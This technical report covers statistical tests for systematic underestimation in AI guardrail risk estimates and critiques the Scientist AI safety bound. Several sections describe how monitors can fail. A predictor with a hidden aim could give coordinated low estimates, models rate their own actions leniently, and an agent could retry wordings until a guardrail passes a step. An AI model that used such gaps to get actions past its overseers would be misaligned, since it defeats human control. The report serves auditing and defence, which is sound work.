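# Detecting Systematic Underestimation in an AI's Risk Estimates

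## What it means for risk estimates to be biased low

Some AI systems assess risk by reading a description of an action, or a piece of text, and returning a probability that a stated harm will follow. Such a system systematically underestimates risk when its errors tend toward low estimates, so that they do not balance out over many answers. A single low answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and often is one, so the bias shows only across a large set of answers. People who grade forecasters, supervise banks, look for cheating in exams or investigate price-fixing have built tests for patterns of this kind, mostly for humans and firms. Using these tests on AI is newer, and some of the uses have been argued for but not yet tried.

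In this report, the predictor is the AI system whose probabilities are being tested. A risk estimate is the probability the predictor gives for a stated harm in answer to one query. A guardrail is a rule that blocks an action when the action's risk estimate reaches a set threshold.

### A guardrail in use

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a developer's guide, describes a filter for its Gemini text models that scores each response for four categories of harm: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category gets a probability score between 0.0 and 1.0, which the filter sorts into one of four levels, from negligible to high. The customer picks the level at which blocking starts. In one sample output, the filter blocked a response that scored 0.954 for dangerous content, which counts as high. The same response scored 0.110 for hate speech and 0.229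 for sexually explicit content, both negligible. By default, the filter also uses a separate severity score, though customers can choose to block on probability alone. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, these filters are off until the customer turns them on.

Google's score is the likelihood that a text belongs to a category of harm, which differs from the probability that somebody comes to harm. Human readers can check within minutes whether a text promotes dangerous goods, but it may take years to learn whether anyone used the text, if that ever comes out. Underestimates are also harder to notice than overestimates, because a score that is too high produces a blocked response and perhaps a complaint, while a score that is too low produces a response that looks like any other.

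Guardrails on coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands by themselves, tend to return a verdict instead of a number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer at OpenAI, which approves or denies requests to act outside a restricted workspace. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing guardrails give only a label, and presents a research system that gives a probability. To train it, Huang, Yao and colleagues had a language model finish the same half-written response sixteen times and used the share of endings that a judge model marked unsafe as the target.

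The non-profit LawZero is working on a design even closer to the definitions above. In a toy case from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing its answer leads to a designated harm, and the system withholds the answer. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so there is no record yet of its estimates in use.

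### Probability, log-odds and calibration

Suppose an agent proposes to delete some files, and the chance that this destroys something irreplaceable is 20%. The odds are the probability that the loss happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, $p/(1-p)$, which here is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, about −1.39.

Now suppose the predictor's estimate is too low by 1.10 on the log-odds scale. Since 1.10 is roughly the natural logarithm of 3, the odds fall by a factor of three, from 0.25 to 0.083, and the estimated risk falls from 20% to 7.7%. If the guardrail's threshold is 10%, it allows a deletion that it should have blocked.

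The log-odds scale is useful because a constant shift multiplies the odds by the same factor at every probability. The shift of 1.10 turns 50% into 25% and 1% into about 0.34%. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points would not work for small risks, since a twelve-point reduction that turns 20% into 8% would turn 1% into a negative probability.

The shift also has the same effect as raising the threshold. With odds cut to a third, the risk estimate reaches 10% only when the actual risk reaches 25%, so the operator's rule is laxer in practice than as written. Setting the threshold at 3.6% would correct for this, but an operator who doesn't know the size of the shift has to guess at a margin, and too wide a margin blocks a lot of harmless work. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists among the open problems how to avoid underestimating harm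 without massively overestimating it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. As *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates, if a calibrated model gives 0.7 to each of 100 events, about 70 should happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates, so a single estimate is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, unless it is 0 or 1 and turns out wrong. If 1,000 deletions each have a real risk of 20%, about 200 will go wrong, but the shifted predictor's estimate of 7.7% implies 77.

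A model can rank risks well and still be poorly calibrated. Shifting every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so a score that depends only on order cannot detect the shift. For example, *Safety Reconstructed*, a September 2026 study of guard models (models that classify content as safe or unsafe), reports in its section on calibration that two of the strongest classifiers it tested gave comparatively unreliable confidence estimates.

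### Random error and directional bias

Part of any predictor's error is noise, which pushes some answers up and others down. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale and is independent from query to query. The average noise over $n$ queries then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for a hundred queries and 0.01 for ten thousand. Directional bias is error that leans to one side on average, and averaging does not shrink it. A bias of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from noise in a single answer, but it is three times the standard deviation of the average noise over a hundred queries and thirty times over ten thousand.

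Unbiased errors cancel only on average, but a guardrail acts on one query at a time, so they still let some dangerous actions through and stop some safe ones. That is a reason to want a better predictor, but a test for directional bias should not flag these errors.

Detecting directional bias requires keeping the sign of each error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures this bias in three language models answering yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defines the signed error as the stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and directional bias as the mean of the signed errors. All three models overestimated on average, by 0.07 to 0.14. The questions were general ones, not about harm, but the same calculation applies to risk estimates.

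Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. It sorts the estimates into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average estimate and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages those gaps. *OptimismBench* (2026) objects that a model with a given calibration error could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither. Using a signed measure, it found that 14 of 16 models were optimistic, meaning they gave good outcomes too much probability relative to bad ones, which is the dangerous direction of error when estimating harm.

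In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same balanced set of harmful and harmless items. Of the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled calibration error (0.127) but missed the most harmful items (54%), while wrongly flagging only about 10% of the harmless ones. Anyone choosing a guardrail by pooled calibration error alone would have picked the model that let the most harmful items through. Llama-3.1-8B erred in the other direction, flagging 85% of the harmless items. Each model's tendency to under-flag or over-flag barely changed between random seeds, and leaving out any one of the seven source benchmarks did not change the models' order. These are small open models, however, and Hu measured confidence in a chosen label rather than the probability of a future harm.

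### The shift model

A simple model puts these pieces together. For query $i$, write $\hat p_i$ for the risk estimate and $r_i$ for the reference, meaning whatever the auditor compares the estimate with. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p_i) = \operatorname{logit}(r_i) - \delta\, b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds of $p$, $\delta$ is the size of the shift, $b_i$ is 1 if query $i$ belongs to the affected set and 0 if it does not, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with an average of zero. A positive $\delta$ means underestimation. In the file-deletion example, $\delta$ was 1.10 and the noise was zero.

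The shift model's form has a close precedent in research on judgment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a "linear in log-odds" model for judgments of whether a cell is a blast (an immature blood cell). One parameter captures systematic over- or under-prediction and is zero when there is none. Another captures judgments that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The shift model keeps the first parameter, lets it apply to some queries and not others, and drops the second. A predictor that is merely too extreme makes its low estimates lower and its high estimates higher, so without the second parameter, its errors on a set of mostly low-risk queries will look like a downward shift.

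*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) splits differences in language models' forecasting scores into bias, noise and information about the outcome, and finds that models trained with different scoring rules improve by different mixtures of the three. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a better overall score that the bias has gone.

Noise that averages to zero in log-odds does not average to zero in probability. If the real risk is 1% and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the mean risk estimate is about 1.6%. A downward shift of nearly half a unit in log-odds would bring that mean back to 1%, and an auditor who looked only at average probabilities would miss the shift.

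When actual outcomes are the reference, the auditor cannot put them into the formula one by one, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and neither value has a finite log-odds. The auditor has to estimate the shift from how often harm occurs across many queries.

### Three shapes of bias

A low bias can affect all of a model's probability estimates. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) gives an early example of what looks like such a general bias. In its experiments, a model was asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not happen. The two should add to 1, but their sum was well below 1, which the paper interprets as a possible bias toward low probabilities.

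The downward shift may also be confined to one topic, which here can mean any class of query that an auditor can describe. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the calibration bias of language-model forecasts as varying across domains and question types, so a predictor can be well calibrated on one subject and biased on another. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a guardrail classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. This is a one-sided error in an identifiable class of cases, though 52 actions is a small sample.

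The last form of bias is a downward shift on a few scattered queries with no obvious common feature. It matters most when a harm can happen only if several approvals are all wrongly granted. Coordinated underestimation is a pattern of low errors that together let a harm through, whether or not anything intends it. The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) depends on how rare such patterns should be.

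### Null hypothesis, false positive rate and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the predictor doesn't have the bias. The null hypothesis is $\delta = 0$ in the shift model and a mean signed error of zero in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The auditor works out how the data would usually look if the null hypothesis were true, and sets a limit beyond which to flag the result. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the predictor is biased.

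The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags a predictor that does not have the bias. At a rate of 5%, an auditor who tests a hundred such predictors should expect about five flags. Power is the chance that the test flags a predictor that does have the bias, and it depends on the size of the shift and the number of queries. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the reference is known exactly and the false positive rate is 5%. If every estimate is shifted by 0.3, a test on the average gap will detect the bias about 44% of the time with 25 queries and about 91% of the time with 100, so a clean result from 25 queries is weak evidence that the predictor does not have the bias.

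Developers also use "false positive rate" for guardrails, in a different sense. The 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic gives for its classifier is the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks. An audit's false positive rate concerns whole predictors rather than individual actions.

Power also depends on the shape of the bias. The table shows results for the same test, under the same assumptions, applied to the average of 1,000 queries.

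| Affected queries | Shift on each | Average shift over all 1,000 | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | nearly 100% |
| 100 on one topic | 0.3 | 0.03 | about 24% |
| 10 scattered | 3 | 0.03 | about 24% |

An auditor who suspected the right topic could test those 100 queries alone and bring the chance of detecting the bias back up to 91%. Scattered underestimates are harder to detect. A shift of 3 cuts the odds by a factor of twenty, enough to turn a 20% risk into 1.2%, yet ten such answers hardly move the average. Testing only those ten would almost always reveal the bias, but an auditor who doesn't know which ten they are has no obvious subset to try.

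### The pattern and its cause

Risk estimates can be biased low because of a flaw in training, such as too few examples of some kind of harm. Incentives can also lower them. LawZero argues that training a model to please its users skews its answers, and Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent optimized to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, which is why they give the approval decision to a separate agent. If one model did both jobs, it could get its own actions approved by estimating their risk as low. The model may also have a hidden aim, with the low estimates serving an outcome the developers never chose. Innocent explanations are possible too, such as a reference that is itself too high.

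*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell unintended bias from deliberate deception. The researchers asked ten language models to rate actions for risk or correctness, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes as a follow-up to the model's own earlier turn. Models often gave more lenient ratings in the follow-up format. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action fresh, and at 0 when the action appeared as its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Khullar and colleagues think the models are very unlikely to be scheming (deliberately deceiving their overseers), even though this pattern resembles a monitor hiding its own misconduct, and they warn that failures of this sort "may not be decisive evidence" of scheming.

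Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about inferring intention from behavior. They accept that intention is hard to be sure of, but propose that it can be recognized when a system reliably produces an outcome that behavior not aimed at it would almost never reach. This test may help rule out chance. It is less useful for distinguishing a hidden aim from a training flaw that happens to affect the same queries, since both could produce identical risk estimates.

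## Why a dangerous predictor would have to err low many times

One wrong "safe" verdict can let a bad action through, but some harms would require a long series of them. Bengio and colleagues use this observation in a safety argument for Scientist AI, the kind of predictor that LawZero is developing. They argue that a predictor could cause such a harm only if its underestimates of risk were coordinated. In their view, few predictors make coordinated errors of this kind, and nothing in the training they propose favors those few.

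### Which predictors count as dangerous

Scientist AI learns from a fixed collection of statements. Most of them record that somebody claimed something, and training treats the claim as something to explain rather than believe. An ideal reasoner would start with a prior probability for each theory of how the world works and update it on these statements to get a Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues write this posterior as $P_n$, where $n$ is the number of statements. Nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly, so training pushes a neural network's estimates toward it. The training loss is zero only if every estimate matches $P_n$, so $P_n$ is the reference in the shift model.

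The designers specify a harmful event $H$. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of $H$ with and without the release, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor is dangerous if, despite this guardrail, its answers over the whole deployment raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than an allowance, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. For example, an allowance of 0.1 lets the odds of $H$ rise by about 10.5%.

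The probabilities in this definition come from $P_n$, not from the real world. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the probability of harm under $P_n$ will also be too low, and a predictor that matches $P_n$ perfectly will still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that a guardrail using $P_n$ itself would stay within the allowance, because many releases that are individually acceptable could together exceed it.

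### The bound

Suppose we sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. The predictors in one band depart from $P_n$ by about the same total amount, but in different places. Among networks with random starting weights, some share of each band is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share in any band. Training may then change the shares. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous share of any band can become, at any step of training. The theorem is

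$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

After any number of training steps, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its starting share, and so at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so it has the same upper bound. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion were initially dangerous in any band, and training multiplied that share by no more than a thousand, the overall chance would be at most one in a million.

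The whole difficulty is therefore showing that the two factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. Their case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on a rule they call consequence-invariance, which forbids training from rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects its answers would have in the world. Training on user approval would break the rule, as would choosing between saved versions of a model by how well each had done after release. The rule still allows the predictor to learn to forecast consequences. Under this rule, training could favor dangerous predictors only by accident, if something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients, happened to correlate with being dangerous. They suggest checking for such accidents by taking predictors with matched losses and testing whether these features distinguish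 the predictors in a stand-in for the dangerous set from the rest.

With unlimited computing power, the network's estimates would approach $P_n$ and neither factor would matter. The theorem is meant for networks whose training stops before their estimates get that close.

### Sparsity within a loss band

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is geometric. The harm-coordination dimension, $m_H$, is the effective number of independent errors that must occur together for the harm to get past the guardrail. The number of ways predictors within a band can differ, $d_B$, is far larger, since it is roughly the number of queries a predictor can answer.

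In the simplest version, a predictor's departure from $P_n$ is an arrow of fixed length that points in a random direction in $d_B$ dimensions. On average, a share $m_H/d_B$ of its squared length lies in the directions that matter for the harm. Suppose the predictor is dangerous only if that share reaches some higher value $v$. The chance of this is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac{d_B}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right)\right], \qquad b = \frac{m_H}{d_B}.$$

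With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, the average share is 1%. If danger required a share of only 2%, the chance of danger would be below about $10^{-849}$.

Real networks need not behave like random arrows, so the general version instead assumes that, within a band, the chance of each harmful pattern is at most $\exp(-d_B\Psi_B)$ for some positive $\Psi_B$. Three corrections then weaken the bound. They account for the number of harmful patterns, any bias toward those patterns in the starting weights, and the possibility that training accidentally makes them more likely. Bengio and colleagues expect the corrections for the number of patterns and for training to grow with $m_H$, not with the much larger $d_B$. The starting weights might even make harmful patterns less likely, because a new network whose outputs begin near zero log-odds gives every harm a probability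 of about 50%, far from a false "safe."

They concede that the sparsity can disappear if harm-relevant errors lie along flat directions, meaning changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss. A band then contains a great many predictors with those errors. In the example above, if a typical predictor already had a 2% share, the formula would give an upper limit of 1, which provides no protection.

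Flat directions might arise if harm queries carry little weight in training. The shift in the file-deletion example, which lowered the estimate of a 20% risk to 7.7%, raises the expected logarithmic loss by about 0.077 per affected query. If harm queries made up 1% of the training weight, a predictor that made this error on every one of them would have an average loss less than 0.001 higher. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety queries a non-negligible weight, but they leave the figure to the designer.

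### The chatbot example and the shared fault

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, over many turns, with the guardrail wrongly passing each reply. Take 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, and suppose that on any one turn 1% of the predictors in a loss band make the dangerous error. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is

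$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The paper calls the 1% illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independent errors, since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern, however their errors are related. But the tiny number comes entirely from assuming independence, and there is little reason to expect independent errors from a single network, which produces all 10,000 estimates with the same weights, learned from the same data.

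If 1 predictor in 1,000 has a fault that lowers all its estimates far enough to pass every one of these replies, the chance that all 10,000 verdicts are wrong is at least $10^{-3}$. If the other 999 predictors err independently on about 0.9% of turns, the error rate on any one turn is still 1%, so checking one turn at a time would show no difference from the independent case. The correlation between errors on two turns is only about 0.1. An error rate of 1% per turn is compatible with any chance from zero to 1% that all the verdicts are wrong. Errors can also be correlated between separately trained models, so a second model is not necessarily an independent check.

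The shared fault is consistent with the theorem. It makes $R_{\text{shell}}$ larger if the starting networks already have it, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ larger if training makes it more common. The 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are both invented figures, and nobody has measured either for a predictor of this kind.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that errors across many outputs tend to raise the loss and so move a predictor into a different band. They also expect a predictor that misread a whole class of harms to give conflicting estimates across paraphrases and logical implications, which the training objective penalizes. This argument is persuasive for a fault that affects every kind of query, but weaker for one confined to harm estimates, which may raise the loss very little. Moving to a different band doesn't fix the simple bound either, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the maximum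 over all bands, and one band full of faulty predictors would push it toward 1. A refined version in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by the chance that training ends up there.

The errors could also line up because the agent being guarded searches for them. In an interview published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio says that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a clever enough agent, trained separately from its guardrail, could find the cases the guardrail gets wrong. Suppose such an agent can try 2,000 wordings of each step, and each wording has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that none passes is about two in a billion, so the agent would almost certainly get all 10,000 steps through. This could happen even if the predictor's errors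 were entirely random, because the agent would keep trying wordings until one passed. Bengio replies that the predictor would also estimate how far to trust each of its answers and reject queries it could not answer reliably. Training the agent and guardrail together should also help. The theorem does not cover adversarial queries.

### The 2025 harm bound

An earlier proposal from the same research program tries to prevent underestimates by deliberately erring high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee averaged its members' harm estimates, lower estimates could outweigh the correct member's warning. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, but it could let a single eccentric member block everything, so the method considers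 only theories that the evidence leaves plausible.

The method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\delta$ be the chance of failure the designer will accept. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk stays at or below the highest estimate among the kept theories at every step, even if the data are not independent draws from one distribution.

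Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem. An agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and an "explosion" ended the episode if a reward went over a limit. There were 1,024 candidate theories with equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0 but few when it was near 1, where explosions were frequent.

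At large $\alpha$, the method still often overestimated harm, but mostly on the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 50%. An auditor who looked only at the average error over all actions could miss this bias on the dangerous actions a guardrail needs to catch.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes the 2025 bound for requiring that the true theory be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the guarantee does not hold at all. Checking that it is included would mean checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The paper presents this as work still to do rather than as a refutation of the bound.

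Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a fallback for independent data. If the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior settles on the candidates closest to it. This does not restore a bound on the real risk, because a theory can fit most of the data closely and still be wrong about a rare harm. The 2026 theorem does not require the true theory to be among the candidates, because it judges danger according to $P_n$, but whether the candidates include the true theory matters again when assessing whether $P_n$ is right about the world.

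### Could accuracy itself favor a hidden aim?

Some critics doubt that training a predictor for accuracy prevents it from developing goals. An older LessWrong discussion, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, includes the argument that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a consequentialist, one that reasons by choosing actions for their outcomes, because such reasoning is so general. If so, ordinary training for accuracy would make dangerous predictors more common, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large even though no one rewarded any outcome. A commenter there answers that developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by confining an existing agent and asking it to forecast. Bengio and colleagues add that a predictor can model people's plans without having any of its own. A hidden planner inside the network would either show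 up in the system's stated explanations or need a sustained pattern of errors on guardrail queries, which they argue is rare.

A similar exchange took place under *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the LessWrong post that announced the original Scientist AI proposal. One commenter thought the post drew too sharp a line between agents and predictors, since a model that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move. The commenter liked the proposal's direction but saw no real assurance of safety in it. Someone replied that dangerous agents become more likely the more training depends on outcomes, especially distant ones, which puts Scientist AI at the safer end of a spectrum, but granted that an agent might emerge there by accident.

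Another commenter brought up drawing a network's weights at random until the network has low loss, which few people would consider safer than ordinary training. Networks found this way are the population that $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes in the low-loss bands, although the comment was not about the 2026 theorem. The bound would be reassuring only if almost all of these networks were safe.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also raises the concern that even an honest answer could be dangerous. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might give a plan that involves building an agent. In the 2026 design, the guardrail is supposed to withhold such a plan if it is too dangerous, so safety again depends on the risk estimate not being too low.

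### Why the trained predictor still needs testing

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If an underestimate lets a harmful action past a guardrail, though, the operator will care just as much even if it was an honest mistake.

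The argument also doesn't cover the guardrails now in use. Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. According to 80,000 Hours, LawZero is experimenting with both training small models from scratch and fine-tuning existing open-weight models, but the fine-tuned models lose the mathematical guarantees.

Once such predictors exist, experiments could test the argument. Bengio and colleagues propose training networks from many random starting points, sorting them by loss, and searching for dangerous ones, especially in the bands where training tends to finish. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. Even with a perfect way to recognize a dangerous predictor, researchers would have to draw about 3,000 predictors at random from a band, and find them all safe,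 to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are dangerous. No feasible sample could show that the dangerous fraction is anywhere near as small as $10^{-20{,}000}$.

An operator has one particular predictor and can test it. A shared fault is the easiest bias to find because it moves every estimate the same way. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000, and an auditor uses a test with 91% power and a 5% false positive rate, as in the earlier example with 100 queries. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000, and a flag raises it only to about 1 in 56. This calculation could be wrong if the predictor answers differently when it detects a test, or if the reference is poor, since the 91% assumes a perfect one. The theorem's reference, $P_n$, is impossible to compute, so the auditor needs another.

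## Comparing estimates with observed harm

The most direct way to check a predictor's risk estimates is to compare them with the harm observed after the actions were carried out. Weather forecasters and medical statisticians have long checked probabilities this way. The same mathematics applies to guardrails, but the tests need a record of outcomes, and there is none for actions the guardrail blocks.

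### Observed minus expected harms

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if harm followed query $i$ and 0 if it did not. If the risk estimates are right, the expected number of harms is their sum. The simplest test subtracts that sum from the number of harms observed and divides by the standard deviation the count should have:

$$Z_{\text{OE}} = \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}}$$

For a predictor without the bias, $Z_{\text{OE}}$ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, unless the expected number of harms is tiny. A large positive value means that more harm occurred than the predictor forecast. An auditor who wants a false positive rate of 0.001 flags values above 3.09 and ignores negative values because they point to overestimation. The formula assumes that harms do not cluster, since clustering would make the count vary more.

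The test is valid even when the estimates depend on one another. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) describes a more general version that weights each difference $Y_i - \hat p_i$. This version remains valid when the forecaster learns from earlier outcomes, as long as each weight depends only on what was known before the outcome. An auditor can therefore drop some queries or give more weight to one topic, provided they decide this before seeing how those cases turned out.

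### How many outcomes the test needs

Suppose a predictor's risk estimates average 0.5% while the true risk is 1%. Write $p_0$ for the stated risk and $p_1$ for the true one. The number of outcomes needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 3.09 for a one-sided false positive rate of 0.001, and $z_\beta$ is 1.28 for a power of 0.9. The numerator combines the noise the auditor must rule out if the predictor is right with the noise that could hide the excess if it is wrong. Here,

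$$n = \left(\frac{3.09 \times 0.0705 + 1.28 \times 0.0995}{0.005}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}800.$$

With 4,800 outcomes, the estimates imply 24 harms, and the auditor should see about 48. The threshold for a flag is $24 + 3.09 \times 4.9$, or just over 39 harms, so a count of 40 is enough. The normal approximation is slightly inaccurate for counts this small. The exact chance of 40 or more harms when 24 are expected is about 0.0017, so a careful auditor would require 41, and would need roughly a tenth more outcomes to keep the power at 0.9.

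If both risks are a hundred times smaller, 0.005% and 0.01%, the same formula gives about 480,000 outcomes. The expected and observed harms are still 24 and 48, because nearly all the information comes from the harms. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests of association between variables and found that adding cases without adding events did not improve power.

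The size of the bias matters even more than the rarity of the harm. The table uses the same false positive rate and power throughout.

| True risk as a multiple of stated risk | Harms expected | Harms seen, on average | Outcomes needed if stated risk is 0.5% | Outcomes needed if stated risk is 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 502 | 603 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 86 | 130 | 17,300 | 1.7 million |
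| 2 | 24 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 1,400 | 140,000 |

Detecting underestimation from outcomes takes many queries, because a single outcome provides very little evidence about whether a risk was 0.5% or 1%. A drop from 1% to 0.5% is a shift of about 0.70 in log-odds. If the auditor knew the true risk of every query, and the predictor's noise had a standard deviation of 1, about 40 queries would be enough to detect that shift at the same false positive rate and power.

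### Spiegelhalter's Z

Evaluators usually grade forecasters with a score that combines all aspects of accuracy, such as the Brier score, which is the average of $(Y_i - \hat p_i)^2$, where lower is better. Systematically underestimating rare harms barely worsens this score. If every action has a 1% risk, a predictor that always answers 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one that always answers 0.5% has an expected score of 0.009925. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scored language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, makes the related point that a constant forecast at the overall frequency can do well when one outcome is much more common.

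In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter turned the Brier score into a test of calibration. It compares the score a predictor received with the score it should expect if its estimates were correct. After some algebra, this becomes

$$Z_{\text{S}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-2\hat p_i)(Y_i-\hat p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2\hat p_i)^2\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}}$$

which is the weighted test with weights of $1-2\hat p_i$. For risk estimates near zero the weights are close to 1, so the result is close to $Z_{\text{OE}}$. If all estimates are 0.5%, the two are identical. An estimate of 50% gets no weight at all, and estimates above 50% get negative weight, so harms that the predictor underestimated in that range push the total down.

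*A Note on Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models with Copas Statistics* (Koziol, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simulation in which each true probability was five percentage points higher than the stated one. The statistic rose, as it should, when the stated probabilities ran from 0 to 45%, but it turned negative when they ran from 50% to 95%, where a one-sided test would have missed the bias. *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, in the documentation for the calibration software package calzone, also warns of limited power when the only change is that the event has become more or less common.

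A positive $Z_{\text{S}}$ also doesn't necessarily mean that risks are too low overall. Koziol applied Spiegelhalter's Z to a standard set of equations for heart disease risk, using ten years of records on 6,520 people. The equations predicted 868.8 cases, and there were 930. Spiegelhalter's Z was 4.78, far above a threshold of 3.09, but the observed-minus-expected test, calculated from Koziol's figures, gives only about 2.4, which is below that threshold. The results differ because the equations tended to underestimate risk for people at low risk and overestimate it for people at high risk. Both errors raise Spiegelhalter's Z, but they partly cancel in the simple count.

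The tests can also disagree in the other direction. *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis* reports a model that slightly overestimated the risk of blood clots. The confidence interval excluded zero bias, yet Spiegelhalter's test did not detect a problem (p = 0.856). The simple count is better for finding directional bias in low risk estimates, because its sign shows only whether the estimates were too high or too low overall.

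### Recalibration regression

A regression can separate a uniform shift from overconfidence. As Lai and colleagues recount, David Cox proposed in 1958 to fit

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y_i=1) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat p_i)$$

and test whether $a=0$ and $b=1$, the values for a calibrated predictor. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain how to read the results in medicine. A positive intercept $a$ means that the model underestimates risk. A slope $b$ below 1 means that its estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too moderate.

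With the slope held at 1, the intercept estimates $\delta$ in the shift model. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* tested, in Taiwan, a score that predicts whether the heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The intercept was +0.71, so the real odds were about twice the predicted odds. The slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1. The score therefore ranked patients sensibly but gave probabilities that were too low throughout the range, as a uniform shift would. In the worked example, 48 harms would give an intercept of about 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.15.

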